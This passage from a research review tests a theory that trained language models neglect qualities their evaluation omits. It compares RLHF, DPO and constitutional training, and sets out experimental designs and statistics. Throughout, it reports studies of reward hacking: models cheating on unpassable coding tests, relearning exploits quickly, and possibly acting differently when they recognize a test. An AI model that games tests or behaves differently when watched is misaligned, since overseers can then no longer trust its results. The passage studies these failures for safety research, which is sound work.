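Neither lack of ability nor a fixed habit learned from the data easily explains these results. The model also increasingly recognized what it was doing. When Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of hacked solutions, the share it acknowledged as incorrect rose from 11 percent at step 40 to 74 percent at step 200. They didn't measure whether rewarding one quality reduced effort on another, so the experiment supports Wang and Huang's axiom that behavior responds to the evaluation, but not their prediction about how a model divides a budget.

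Difficulty can also change how much a model hacks while its training stays the same. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studied models facing coding tests that no honest solution could pass. The researchers used stories about everyday tasks going well or badly to find a direction in each model's activations that tracked how badly a task was going. In Qwen3.6-27B, activity along this direction rose over the ten turns before the model cheated. Subtracting some of the direction from the model's activations reduced cheating on one task from 97 to 39 percent, and adding it on another task raised cheating from 41 to 87 percent.

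But in GPT-OSS-20B, the same measure didn't separate runs where the model cheated from runs where it failed without cheating. Still, the Qwen result is a reason to match difficulty when comparing covered and uncovered qualities, because if the uncovered ones are harder, repeated failure might explain the extra hacking.

### Separating what a model believes from what it values

Researchers can also test ability directly by asking the model about the facts separately from the task. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient was ill, separately asked for a diagnostic decision, and estimated how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm.

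The probability matters because one decision can fit very different priorities. Leave aside the option of deferring, and suppose a model says that a patient is healthy. That decision minimizes its expected cost if

$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed illness}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to illness. If $p$ is 30 percent, the model must consider a missed illness less than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it wrongly believes that $p$ is 10 percent, it could consider a missed illness almost nine times as bad and still make the same decision. A developer who saw only the decision might blame the model's priorities for what was really a factual error.

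Yamin and colleagues tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, and found that all of them struggled to describe the weights that best explained their own decisions. A model's own account of how much it values accuracy is therefore poor evidence about $\lambda$ and can't replace estimating $\lambda$ from its decisions.

### Order, budget and tools

With equal returns to effort, qualities with a higher distortion index should also keep or gain more effort relative to the ideal. Since $D_i = \lambda r_i/w_i + (1-\lambda)$, the predicted order of the qualities depends only on each one's reward divided by its true weight, so researchers can write it down without knowing $\lambda$. With six qualities, a random guess at the full order has a 1 in 720 chance of being correct.

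Nobody can observe the ideal allocation, so researchers would have to compare two trained models. The prediction is sharper under square-root returns. When one reward changes, every quality whose reward stays the same should lose the same percentage of its effort, whether or not the evaluation covers it. There is no reason to expect equal losses if the cause is lack of ability or spurious patterns. Wrongly weighted rewards would produce the same order, however, because the index already includes the weights.

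Changing the token limit tests whether the model has a fixed effort budget. Under the theorem, doubling the budget from 3 to 6 in the worked example doubles the effort on every quality, so accuracy improves but still gets about 3 percent of the effort. If the model lacks ability, extra tokens should do little for accuracy. If each unit of effort carries a penalty of 0.5, the optimal total effort is only 8.06, so raising the limit from 10 to 20 changes nothing. Unused tokens would be evidence against a fixed budget.

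Wang and Huang propose a different test, in which researchers give the same base model more tools and check whether qualities that the evaluation doesn't measure get worse. A decline alone is weak evidence, because more tools can also make a task harder. The test also needs a version in which the evaluation measures those qualities. If they decline just as much in that version, difficulty is the better explanation.

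The prediction also depends on what happens to the rewards. The earlier calculations showed that once coverage is low, a further fall can shrink the loss if the reward for each covered quality is fixed, or increase it if the total reward is fixed. Unless researchers specify the rewards before adding tools, a defender of the theorem could accept either result.

### Are the model's choices consistent?

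Wang and Huang suggest testing whether a model's use of tokens is consistent with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists apply to people's choices. Suppose a model has 10 tokens to use on checking facts and improving style. When a fact check takes 1 token and a style edit takes 2, it makes two checks and four edits. When a check takes 2 tokens and an edit takes 1, it makes four checks and two edits. Each time, the other combination would have taken only 8 tokens. No objective that increases with both checks and edits fits these choices, because each combination would have to be better than the other.

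A common measure of such contradictions is the critical cost efficiency index, the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. It is 0.8 in this example and 1 for consistent choices. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing objective with diminishing returns could have produced them.

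Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 decisions about dividing 100 points between two goods. Depending on the type of good, 81 to 95 of every 100 sets were perfectly consistent, and the average consistency index was at least 0.997, higher than for people. But when the researchers reworded the same budgets, stating prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the averages fell to between 0.70 and 0.90.

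Later work has found similar sensitivity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how coherent models are about economic content from how well they ignore irrelevant features of a choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. A distortion index estimated with one prompt might therefore not hold for another.

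Passing the test proves little about the theorem. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) emphasizes that consistency doesn't restrict which objective a model has, so a consistent model could have terrible priorities. In the worked example, a model with effective weights of 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5 would pass, and so would a model with those weights reversed, which would favor accuracy.

Even an animal as simple as a worm can pass a test for utility maximization. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports choices that look like utility maximization, and includes a proof that choices between two foods will not contradict each other as long as the worm's preference for a food rises, or at least does not fall, as that food becomes easier to get relative to the other.

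Almost any behavior passes the GARP test when there are many qualities. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that for a fixed number of choices, the share of possible behavior that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. In its simulations with 10 choices among 24 goods, 99.96 percent of random behavior passed. The test also needs prices to change, because a model that always spends its whole budget can't violate GARP if researchers vary only the budget.

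The theorem implies that each quality contributes separately to a sum, which is much more restrictive than GARP. Crawford and Tian also tested a weaker version of this condition, in which the 24 goods form six groups and only the groups have to contribute separately. Only 0.5 percent of random behavior passed. Researchers who want to test Wang and Huang's formula should therefore test whether each quality contributes separately to a sum.

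### Choosing λ or the list of qualities afterward

A signature is useful only if nobody can adjust the theorem after seeing the result. The alignment gap $\lambda$ makes such adjustments easy. All three combinations in the table produce the efforts in the original example (2.33, 0.58 and 0.09), but they predict different results when the reward for accuracy is 1.5.

| $\lambda$ | Reward for thoroughness | Reward for clarity | Predicted efforts after rewarding accuracy |
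|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 6 | 2.26, 0.57, 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.00, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.93, 0.23, 1.83 |

Someone who chose $\lambda$ and the rewards after seeing the result could explain any effort on accuracy between 0.09 and 3. Only the direction of the change, not its size, would then be a real prediction.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by setting the new reward relative to an existing one. The allocation depends on $\lambda$ and the rewards only through $\lambda r_i/(1-\lambda)$, which is the same in every row of the table (4 for thoroughness and 1.5 for clarity). If accuracy has the same reward as clarity, all three rows predict 2.00, 0.50 and 0.50. This prediction assumes that accuracy and clarity have equal true weights and equal returns to effort, but it doesn't require knowing $\lambda$.

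The list of qualities is just as adjustable. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of qualities depends on how the analyst divides them up, and say that their results hold for any division as long as the evaluation misses at least one quality. That makes the theorem more general but harder to refute. If accuracy doesn't fall, a defender can split it into accuracy about common facts and accuracy about rare ones, or propose that some unmeasured quality has fallen instead. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to decide which qualities to list, how to score each one and which ones the evaluation covers before seeing the results.

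### Models that recognize tests

Estimating $\lambda$ by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation can give a biased result if the model recognizes tests, because a laboratory condition without evaluation may still look like a test. Suppose a model gives accuracy a weight of 1 when it detects no evaluation and 0.5 when it detects one. The correct estimate is $1 - 0.5/1 = 0.5$. If the model mistakes 80 percent of the unevaluated prompts for tests, its average weight on those prompts is 0.6, and the estimate falls to $1 - 0.5/0.6$, or about 0.17.

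The error can also go the other way. A model might act more thorough than usual whenever it suspects a test, even if the rewards under study had no effect on it. The comparison would then give a positive $\lambda$ even though training hadn't distorted the model's ordinary work.

An estimate of $\lambda$ can also become outdated quickly. After 80 steps with the gold reward, the coding model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment hacked in only about 3 percent of attempts. When the original flawed tests returned, the model reached sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This was hard to predict from its behavior under the gold reward, although it could still identify the exploits when asked directly. Researchers therefore need to estimate $\lambda$ for the stage of training they want to make predictions about.

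### Reading reward weights from inside a model

Estimating the reward weights in advance is a different problem. One possible approach is to look inside the reward model, and Nadaf's software, reward-lens, offers several tools for this. Its "distortion index" differs from Wang and Huang's, so it can't test their prediction. For agents with tools, the software also multiplies its index by a rule-of-thumb factor and caps the result at 1. For an agent with ten tools, the factor is about 6.6, so all qualities with an initial value above about 0.15 get the maximum score and can no longer be ranked against each other. Nadaf proposes checking the index by training a model against a reward that omits one quality, but hasn't run the experiment.

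The software's main finding is that weights read directly off a model can be misleading. A typical reward model ends with a linear step, so its score is exactly the sum of contributions from its internal components. Nadaf compared the size of each contribution with a causal measure, which is the change in the score when that component's activity on a preferred answer is replaced with its activity on the rejected one. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation was −0.256 in the reward model Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in another, ArmoRM. A large contribution therefore did not indicate a large causal effect. In one Skywork example, a component in the last layer contributed most, but replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by far the most.

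These averages come from just one pair of answers for each of three qualities. The result still shows that an exact breakdown of a score can be a poor guide to what will change it. Because the components aren't qualities such as accuracy, though, it doesn't show that Wang and Huang's proposed gradient method gives the wrong weights.

In Nadaf's data, adding an internal direction for verbosity raised Skywork's score, which suggests a positive reward weight on length. But when the model scored pairs of answers with the same content, it scored the shorter ones higher. Adding a direction for confidence and adding one for hedging also each raised the score, even though the two are close to opposites, so the directions probably captured something besides the qualities they were named after. The length comparison used only three pairs, so the conflict may disappear in a larger sample. Until someone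 resolves it, scoring pairs of answers that differ in one quality is the safer way to estimate a reward weight.

### Predictions to write down before the experiment

The table lists results that would count against the theorem as a description of a particular model, though not against its mathematics.

| Prediction | Rival it helps to exclude | Result that would count against the theorem | What to fix in advance |
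|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding accuracy improves it and lowers the other qualities | Lack of ability | Accuracy improves and the others hold steady, with the token limit still binding | Token limit, size of the new reward, which qualities are separate |
| Correcting the other rewards leaves accuracy too low | Wrongly weighted rewards | Accuracy recovers fully without any reward | True weights, what counts as full recovery |
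| Rebalancing the data leaves accuracy low | Spurious patterns | Accuracy recovers while the rewards stay the same | Which patterns to remove, how to check the rewards |
| Qualities change in the order of the distortion index | Lack of ability, spurious patterns | The order is no better than chance | List of qualities, true weights, reward weights |
| A larger budget improves accuracy but not its share of effort | Lack of ability, effort with a price | The model leaves tokens unused, or accuracy's share rises sharply | Range of budgets, how to measure effort |
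| More tools harm a quality more when the evaluation omits it | Harder tasks | The quality declines just as much when covered | Tool sets, total reward, task difficulty |
| Choices fit a sum of separate qualities | Priorities that shift with the wording | Contradictions exceed an agreed threshold | Prices, prompt wording, threshold |

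## Testing the claim across training methods

Each of these predictions is about a single model. To test whether they hold for RLHF, DPO and constitutional training, researchers have to train models with each method and keep everything else the same. Existing studies hold only some conditions constant, so it helps to start with the full design.

### A matched experiment

To test whether models neglect accuracy when the evaluation omits it, researchers could take one fine-tuned model at each of several sizes and have each model write pairs of answers to a fixed set of prompts. One group of raters would check the facts before choosing between the answers, while another would judge only thoroughness and clarity. Both groups would compare the same pairs, but the second group's labels would largely leave out accuracy.

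The researchers then train some models on each set of labels with RLHF and others with DPO. Constitutional AI mainly changes the source of the labels, so it needs its own comparison. A model labels the same pairs by applying written principles that either include or omit one about accuracy, and the researchers again train with both reinforcement learning and DPO. Two kinds of judge, two ways of optimizing and two levels of coverage make eight groups at each model size. By varying all of these together, the researchers can find out, for example, whether coverage matters only in small models, or more under DPO than under RLHF.

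A comparison of training methods has to use the same starting model for each, because the starting model can change which method performs best. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives an example.

The win rates exclude ties and compare each trained model with the original instruction-tuned Qwen model. When training started from that original model, DPO won 46.9 percent of comparisons and direct training on a reward won 72.4 percent. When it started from a fine-tuned version, DPO won 82.0 percent and direct training won 73.8 percent. Supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 79.0 percent, so DPO's high score came mostly from its starting point. With Gemma models, direct training had the higher win rate from both starting points.

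Bai and colleagues used the same prompts and hyperparameters for all their reinforcement learning runs. But their RLHF runs started from a pretrained model, while their constitutional runs started from a model they had already fine-tuned on revised answers. The constitutional models did very well on harmlessness, but the comparison can't separate the effect of AI labels from the effect of the earlier fine-tuning.

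Both methods should also be trained on the same comparisons. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that better preferred answers consistently improved DPO's results, while the quality of the rejected answers had little effect when the preferred answers were held fixed. A DPO run on a public dataset with polished preferred answers therefore has an advantage unrelated to the method. The amount of data also matters. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

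Training must never use the gold reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this rule in a comparison of algorithms, where the gold reward is an independent check of each answer's accuracy. The 500 training examples mix benign and risky cases, but the reward function has no access to which are which. The labels on another 500 examples are used only for analysis afterward.

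Researchers should register their predictions and planned analysis before training. Gao and colleagues did something similar for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose a formula for the gold score using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

### Comparing methods at equal drift

Comparing models at the end of training can mislead, because one method may have moved its model much further than another. Comparing them at the same KL divergence from the starting model may not solve this, since Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 5.9, while reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A model can drift in ways that don't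 affect its reward, or change its behavior a lot through a small, targeted shift.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against drift from the starting model, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Comparisons at equal drift are still worth reporting because developers often limit drift.

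The amount of drift at which two methods are compared can also determine which one scores higher. For example, two hypothetical methods could have gold scores that follow the earlier formula, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Method A has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and method B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$.

| Point of comparison | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
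| $d = 2$ | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| $d = 6$ | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Each method's own peak | 1.36, at $d = 2.7$ | 1.59, at $d = 5.3$ |

A looks like the better choice at $d = 2$ but very bad at $d = 6$, so the researchers should fix several levels of drift in advance and save models throughout training. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, runs with loose limits on drift did best after training on only a quarter of the data, so a single measurement at the end would have missed the peak.

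Researchers should also compare the methods at equal proxy scores. One reward model trained on the shared comparisons can score the answers from every method, including DPO. If researchers use gold scores to find each method's peak, they need fresh gold labels for the final comparison, because the scores at those peaks will be partly due to lucky measurements.

### What cheaper designs put at risk

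Few researchers can afford this experiment on large models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual substitutes. It defines the effect of a change as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for one particular training recipe. A study can get this effect wrong in four ways. The estimate may be too noisy (statistical validity), the difference may have another cause (internal validity), the effect may not hold for the recipe of interest (external validity), or the study may have changed or measured the wrong thing (construct validity).

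Researchers can repeat experiments on small models and control what changes, but the results may not generalize to larger models or other settings. König and colleagues cite a case where researchers used small models to accurately predict the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model with a thousandth of the compute, but also cases where predictions failed once the training data or other settings changed. Experiments on small models alone can't show whether a given prediction will hold. A small model may also be unable to find an exploit that a larger one would discover, so the absence of reward hacking in a small model may be very weak evidence that a larger one won't do it.

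Comparisons of published models avoid the problem of size, but they can make it hard to tell what caused a difference. For example, newer models need less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but both their architectures and their training data have changed, so either could explain the improvement. The earlier comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero has the same weakness. Adding more model families increases the sample, but an average over families can hide an effect that differs between them. Developers also often keep the relevant details secret.

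A third option is to run the experiment inside a single training run. Researchers could randomly choose half the tasks, reward accuracy on those and ignore it on the rest. But every task updates the same model. If learning to check facts on the rewarded tasks carries over to the others, accuracy will improve on both, and rewarding it will seem to make no difference. König and colleagues call this interference and note that researchers have paid it little attention.

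Using a cheaper substitute for the treatment or the outcome threatens construct validity. A short round of DPO on a finished chat model isn't the same treatment as a full post-training pipeline. Using a reward model as the gold reward substitutes its scores for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy and gold models may share errors.

### Over-optimization under RLHF and DPO

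In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell when they trained with one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, in one setting. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same failure with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. During training, the share of answers that an automatic checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. All five repetitions moved in the same direction, and a different mixture of fine-tuning data gave a similar result. Because the paper used only one training algorithm, it tests whether reward hacking happens but not whether methods differ.

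Rafailov and colleagues extended the curves to DPO, IPO and SLiC in 2024 and also tried a length correction on their 2.8-billion-parameter model. Performance still declined at high drift, so length wasn't the only thing the model exploited. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that several such losses reached similar peaks at similar drift. This is somewhat at odds with the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model, which showed little or no decline. The shape of the loss may matter much more at some model sizes than at others.

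Neither study included reinforcement learning on fresh answers, but *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tested it on four public datasets. Online methods, which train on fresh answers, and offline methods, which use stored data, both improved and then declined as drift increased. The online methods generally did better at equal drift, and their peak performance was higher on every dataset.

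*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods under more closely matched conditions. Both started from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the same human comparisons of dialogues. GRPO optimized the model against a reward model trained from the same base. GPT-5.2 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

DPO's win rate rose and then fell, even though the model kept getting better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in held-out data. RLHF's win rate kept rising along with its learned reward over the whole tested range. At low drift, before its decline, DPO had the higher win rate, which is the opposite of the general pattern in the 2024 study. The two studies used different models and judges, so the disagreement can't be attributed to any single difference. Still, the results show that it is not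 safe to generalize that RLHF is better than DPO at equal drift.

RLHF may still over-optimize. Its win rate might have fallen if He and colleagues had trained for longer, as the gold score eventually did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In a wider set of runs, He and colleagues found that models trained on fresh answers eventually disagreed with human preferences more than half the time, which they attribute partly to exploitation of the reward model. However, this measure tests how well each model's implicit DPO reward ranks stored answers, not how good the model's own answers are. Their DPO result shows that the two can move in opposite directions.

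The choice of gold reward or dataset can also change which training method ranks higher. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, DPO's answers beat the starting model's 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.6 percent for GRPO's, averaged over three runs. But GRPO had the higher average score from Skywork, an independent reward model, at 8.2 against 6.6. GRPO also had the higher win rate on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, at 74.2 percent against 69.1.

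### Rankings that change with size and quality

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen models of four sizes in the same software framework and tested them on grade-school math problems. The table includes SimPO, a version of DPO with no reference model, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
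|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (SGRPO) | 58.0% | Not run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO rose from last place to first, and supervised fine-tuning fell from second place to last. Li calls this a complete inversion, although IPO stayed ahead of KTO. Li trained the larger models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but updated all the weights of the smaller models in this table. Li trained 3-billion-parameter models both ways and found little difference, but didn't have the resources to run the same check at 7 billion.

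Formatting may explain much of the reversal, because the main score counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, a more lenient rule would lower SimPO's accuracy by 4.9 points, to about 80.9 percent, and raise supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9 points, to about 80.3 percent, nearly eliminating the 9.4-point gap. The experiment also measured math accuracy rather than reward hacking, so it doesn't test Wang and Huang's claim, though it is a good reason to vary model size in a test that does.

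An overall score can also hide how methods differ on individual qualities. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, which combines preference learning with supervised fine-tuning. All four methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used a shared pool of data. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and KTO were the most factual, PPO and DPO were the safest, and PPO best balanced conciseness with offering constructive alternatives when refusing a harmful request.

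This is closer to what the theorem describes because it measures qualities separately, but some of the measurements are shaky. The AI judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4 percent of safety judgments but only 63.2 percent of conciseness judgments. Janiak and colleagues also didn't vary which qualities the preference data rewarded, so a method might score badly on factuality either because it neglects qualities the data didn't reward or because it learned less from data that did reward factuality.

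### Tests that include constitutional training

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same starting model with RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI and then compares reward hacking. The nearest studies each address part of the question.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares training on human labels (RLHF) with training on labels from an AI model (RLAIF). In direct comparisons, RLAIF models beat RLHF models 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. In a test of harmless dialogue, 88 percent of the RLAIF models' answers were harmless, compared with 76 percent for RLHF. The harmlessness result suggests that the source of the labels can matter, even though it made little difference in the other two tests.

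Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested in *It's Just a Small Weapon* whether constitutional training protects a model from later learning to reward hack. They trained copies of the open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules, one of which forbade gaming an evaluation. The training combined synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with an AI judge. They then gave these models and the original the same reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests.

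The original model's hacking rate on a set of impossible coding problems rose from 3 to 38 percent. The constitutional models also learned to hack on these problems, but after the same training they hacked only about half as often as the original model on short text tasks unlike the coding environments. Mixing rewards for following the constitution into about a quarter of each training step didn't reduce hacking on the coding problems.

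These results suggest that constitutional training doesn't stop a model from responding to a flawed reward, but that its effects can survive elsewhere. The experiments used only one model, with one round of training per constitution, and every environment in the later training was exploitable. Constitutional training was also added before another method, so the results don't show how it would compare with RLHF or DPO as a replacement.

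### How many training runs does a comparison need?

Suppose models trained with one method hack on 10 percent of outputs and models trained with another hack on 15 percent. The researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the rates are really equal. If every output were independent, each method would need

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 686$$

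outputs, where $p_1 = 0.10$, $p_2 = 0.15$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.125.

But outputs from one training run aren't independent. A run that happens to discover an exploit early may use it everywhere, while another run with the same settings never finds it. The within-run correlation, $\rho$, measures how much more alike two outputs are when they come from the same run. With $m$ outputs per run, the required number of outputs grows by a factor of

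$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $m = 500$ and $\rho = 0.05$, this factor is 25.95, so each method needs about 17,800 outputs, or 36 runs. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that the underlying hacking rates of runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which is more than the difference the researchers want to detect.

| Outputs per run | Within-run correlation | Runs needed per method |
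|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 35 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 139 |

Collecting ten times as many outputs from each run reduces the number of runs needed by only one, because the extra outputs provide more information about that run without showing how runs vary. A pilot study should estimate the correlation between outputs from the same run before researchers choose the number of runs.

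For a 7-billion-parameter model, the compute required is large but not unreasonable. In He and colleagues' experiments, a DPO run took 18.7 GPU-hours and a GRPO run took 30.6, including its reward model. At those rates, 36 runs of each would take about 1,800 GPU-hours. Testing whether the effect of coverage differs by 5 points between two methods takes roughly twice as many runs in each of four groups, because the test compares two differences.

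Published comparisons usually have far fewer runs. With three runs per method and the same correlation, the rate would have to rise from 10 percent to about 31 percent for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. That estimate is optimistic because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation. Repeated runs must also differ from one another. Li discovered that a bug in a common training library had made runs with different random seeds come out identical. Such runs look perfectly consistent but provide no evidence about variation.

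### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

A test for a difference measures how surprising the data would be if two methods were equal. In a small study, almost no result is surprising, so the test can miss even a large difference. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* calls the two kinds of model "equally preferred" because the win rate isn't significantly different from 50 percent. That may be right, but the test alone can't establish that they are equally preferred.

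Li's comparison of 20 versions of DPO is a clearer example. ORPO beat standard DPO by 4.12 points over five runs each, with a p-value of 0.013. Because Li made 19 comparisons with DPO, the p-value had to be below about 0.0026 to count as significant, and this one wasn't. The correction is sensible, since one comparison in 19 can easily look good by luck. But before any correction, the reported averages and variation give a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 6 points for ORPO's lead, which is hardly evidence that the two methods perform alike.

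Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes that the methods differ until the data show otherwise. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They declare the methods equivalent only if they can reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is above the margin and the hypothesis that it is below minus the margin. With a 5 percent risk of error, this means checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. In the invented studies below, the margin is 5 percentage points and the outputs are independent.

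| Hacking rates | Outputs per method | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 14% | 50 | −6.7 to 14.7 points | No | No |
| 10% and 10.5% | 1,000 | −1.7 to 2.7 points | No | Yes |
| 10% and 12% | 5,000 | 1.0 to 3.0 points | Yes | Yes |

The first study is uninformative. The third finds a real difference, but one within the margin the researchers chose as too small to matter. A wide margin therefore makes equivalence easy to claim. If both methods have a true hacking rate of 10 percent, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 5 points requires about 32 runs per method, with 500 outputs per run and a correlation of 0.05. A margin of 2 points requires about 200 runs per method.

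### Which results would count against the claim

Wang and Huang's claim to cover every training method implies that leaving accuracy out of the evaluation reduces accuracy under each one. It doesn't imply that accuracy falls by the same amount each time, as the earlier comparison of two values of $\lambda$ showed. Many apparent contradictions count only against a claim that the amounts are equal.

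| Result | Against the same direction? | Against equal size? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting accuracy lowers it by 10 points under RLHF and 4 under DPO, with narrow intervals | No | Yes |
| Omitting accuracy lowers it under RLHF and raises it under DPO | Yes | Yes |
| Omitting accuracy lowers it by 10 points under RLHF, and an equivalence test puts DPO's effect within 1 point of zero | Yes, for any effect large enough to matter | Yes |
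| The effect is significant under RLHF but not under DPO | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| The methods change rank as models get larger, with coverage fixed | No | Not by itself |

The fourth result is easy to misread. Suppose omitting accuracy lowers it by 6 points under RLHF and 3 under DPO, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of about 3.5. That is compatible with equal effects, so the researchers have to test the difference directly.

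By this standard, He and colleagues' results show that overall quality can change differently under RLHF and DPO within the range they tested. The results don't contradict the claim that the direction is the same, because the experiment didn't vary coverage and a rising win rate can hide a decline in one quality. Li's rankings don't contradict it either, since a method can produce the best math scores and still neglect whatever was missing from its training data.

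If omitting accuracy clearly did no harm under DPO, that would count against an effect in the same direction. Wang and Huang could still reply that those models had unused effort, so the theorem's fixed budget didn't apply. Unused tokens would support this reply. If it is correct, the theorem still holds but doesn't cover DPO under those training conditions.

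## Testing the claim on deployed systems

Suppose matched experiments showed that leaving accuracy out of the evaluation makes models less accurate under RLHF, DPO and constitutional training. A company that uses an AI coding assistant still couldn't conclude that the assistant neglects whatever its developer left out of the evaluation. The assistant probably went through several training stages, some of which the developer may not have disclosed. It runs in a scaffold, responds to users who word their requests in their own way, and sometimes works alongside other agents. The developer also updates it every few months. Each of these differences can violate an assumption that held in the experiment.

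| What changes | Assumption that can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed or undisclosed training | One set of reward weights and one $\lambda$ describe all of training | The same model before and after each stage |
| Scaffold and tools | The effort budget, the available actions and the checks on the work match the experiment | Each model with several scaffolds, and each scaffold with several models |
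| Users | The wording of a task doesn't affect the model's priorities | How well results from some wordings and languages predict behavior in others |
| Other agents | One agent's cheating doesn't affect another's | Cheating in whole groups, with random assignment of what agents see |
| Updates | The model that researchers tested is the one people use | The same tests on the old and new versions |

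### Changing only the wording

In Wang and Huang's formula, the weight on each quality depends on the evaluation and the true objective, so rewording a task shouldn't matter if users still want the same thing. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested a similar assumption with seven games from experimental economics. They wrote 40 versions of each game, with different stories but the same rules and payoffs.

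For each version, they varied the amounts at stake and recorded the model's choices. They then fitted a regression to the choices from several versions, using only the payoffs as inputs, and applied it to a version they had left out. Because some choices are hard to predict in any wording, they compared these predictions with those of a second regression, fitted to the left-out version itself. The loss is the total variation distance between the two sets of results:

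$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\hat c,\,c}\bigl|\,p_1(\hat c, c) - p_2(\hat c, c)\,\bigr|$$

Here $p_1(\hat c, c)$ is the share of cases in which the first regression predicts $\hat c$ and the model chooses $c$, and $p_2$ is the same share for the second regression. A loss of zero means the two regressions are interchangeable. With a loss of 0.35, a rule that scores every pair of prediction and choice from 0 to 1 could give the two regressions average scores that differ by up to 0.35.

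| Game | What the model decides | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery Choice | Which gamble to take | 0.052 |
| Beauty Contest | A guess at a fraction of everyone's average guess | About 0.20 |
| Normal Form | A move in a two-player game with a payoff table | About 0.20 |
| Public Goods | How much to put into a shared pot | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | How to split money when the other player can refuse | 0.480 |
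| Dictator | How much money to give away | 0.525 |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner who may return some | 0.525 |

The four models that played all seven games (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) had an average loss of 0.349. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the average loss from 0.373 to 0.326, but raised it by 21 percent in the Ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, had losses between 0.049 and 0.129. However, Dong and colleagues tested it only in the three games where the other models had their smallest losses, so it may do worse in games about sharing and trust.

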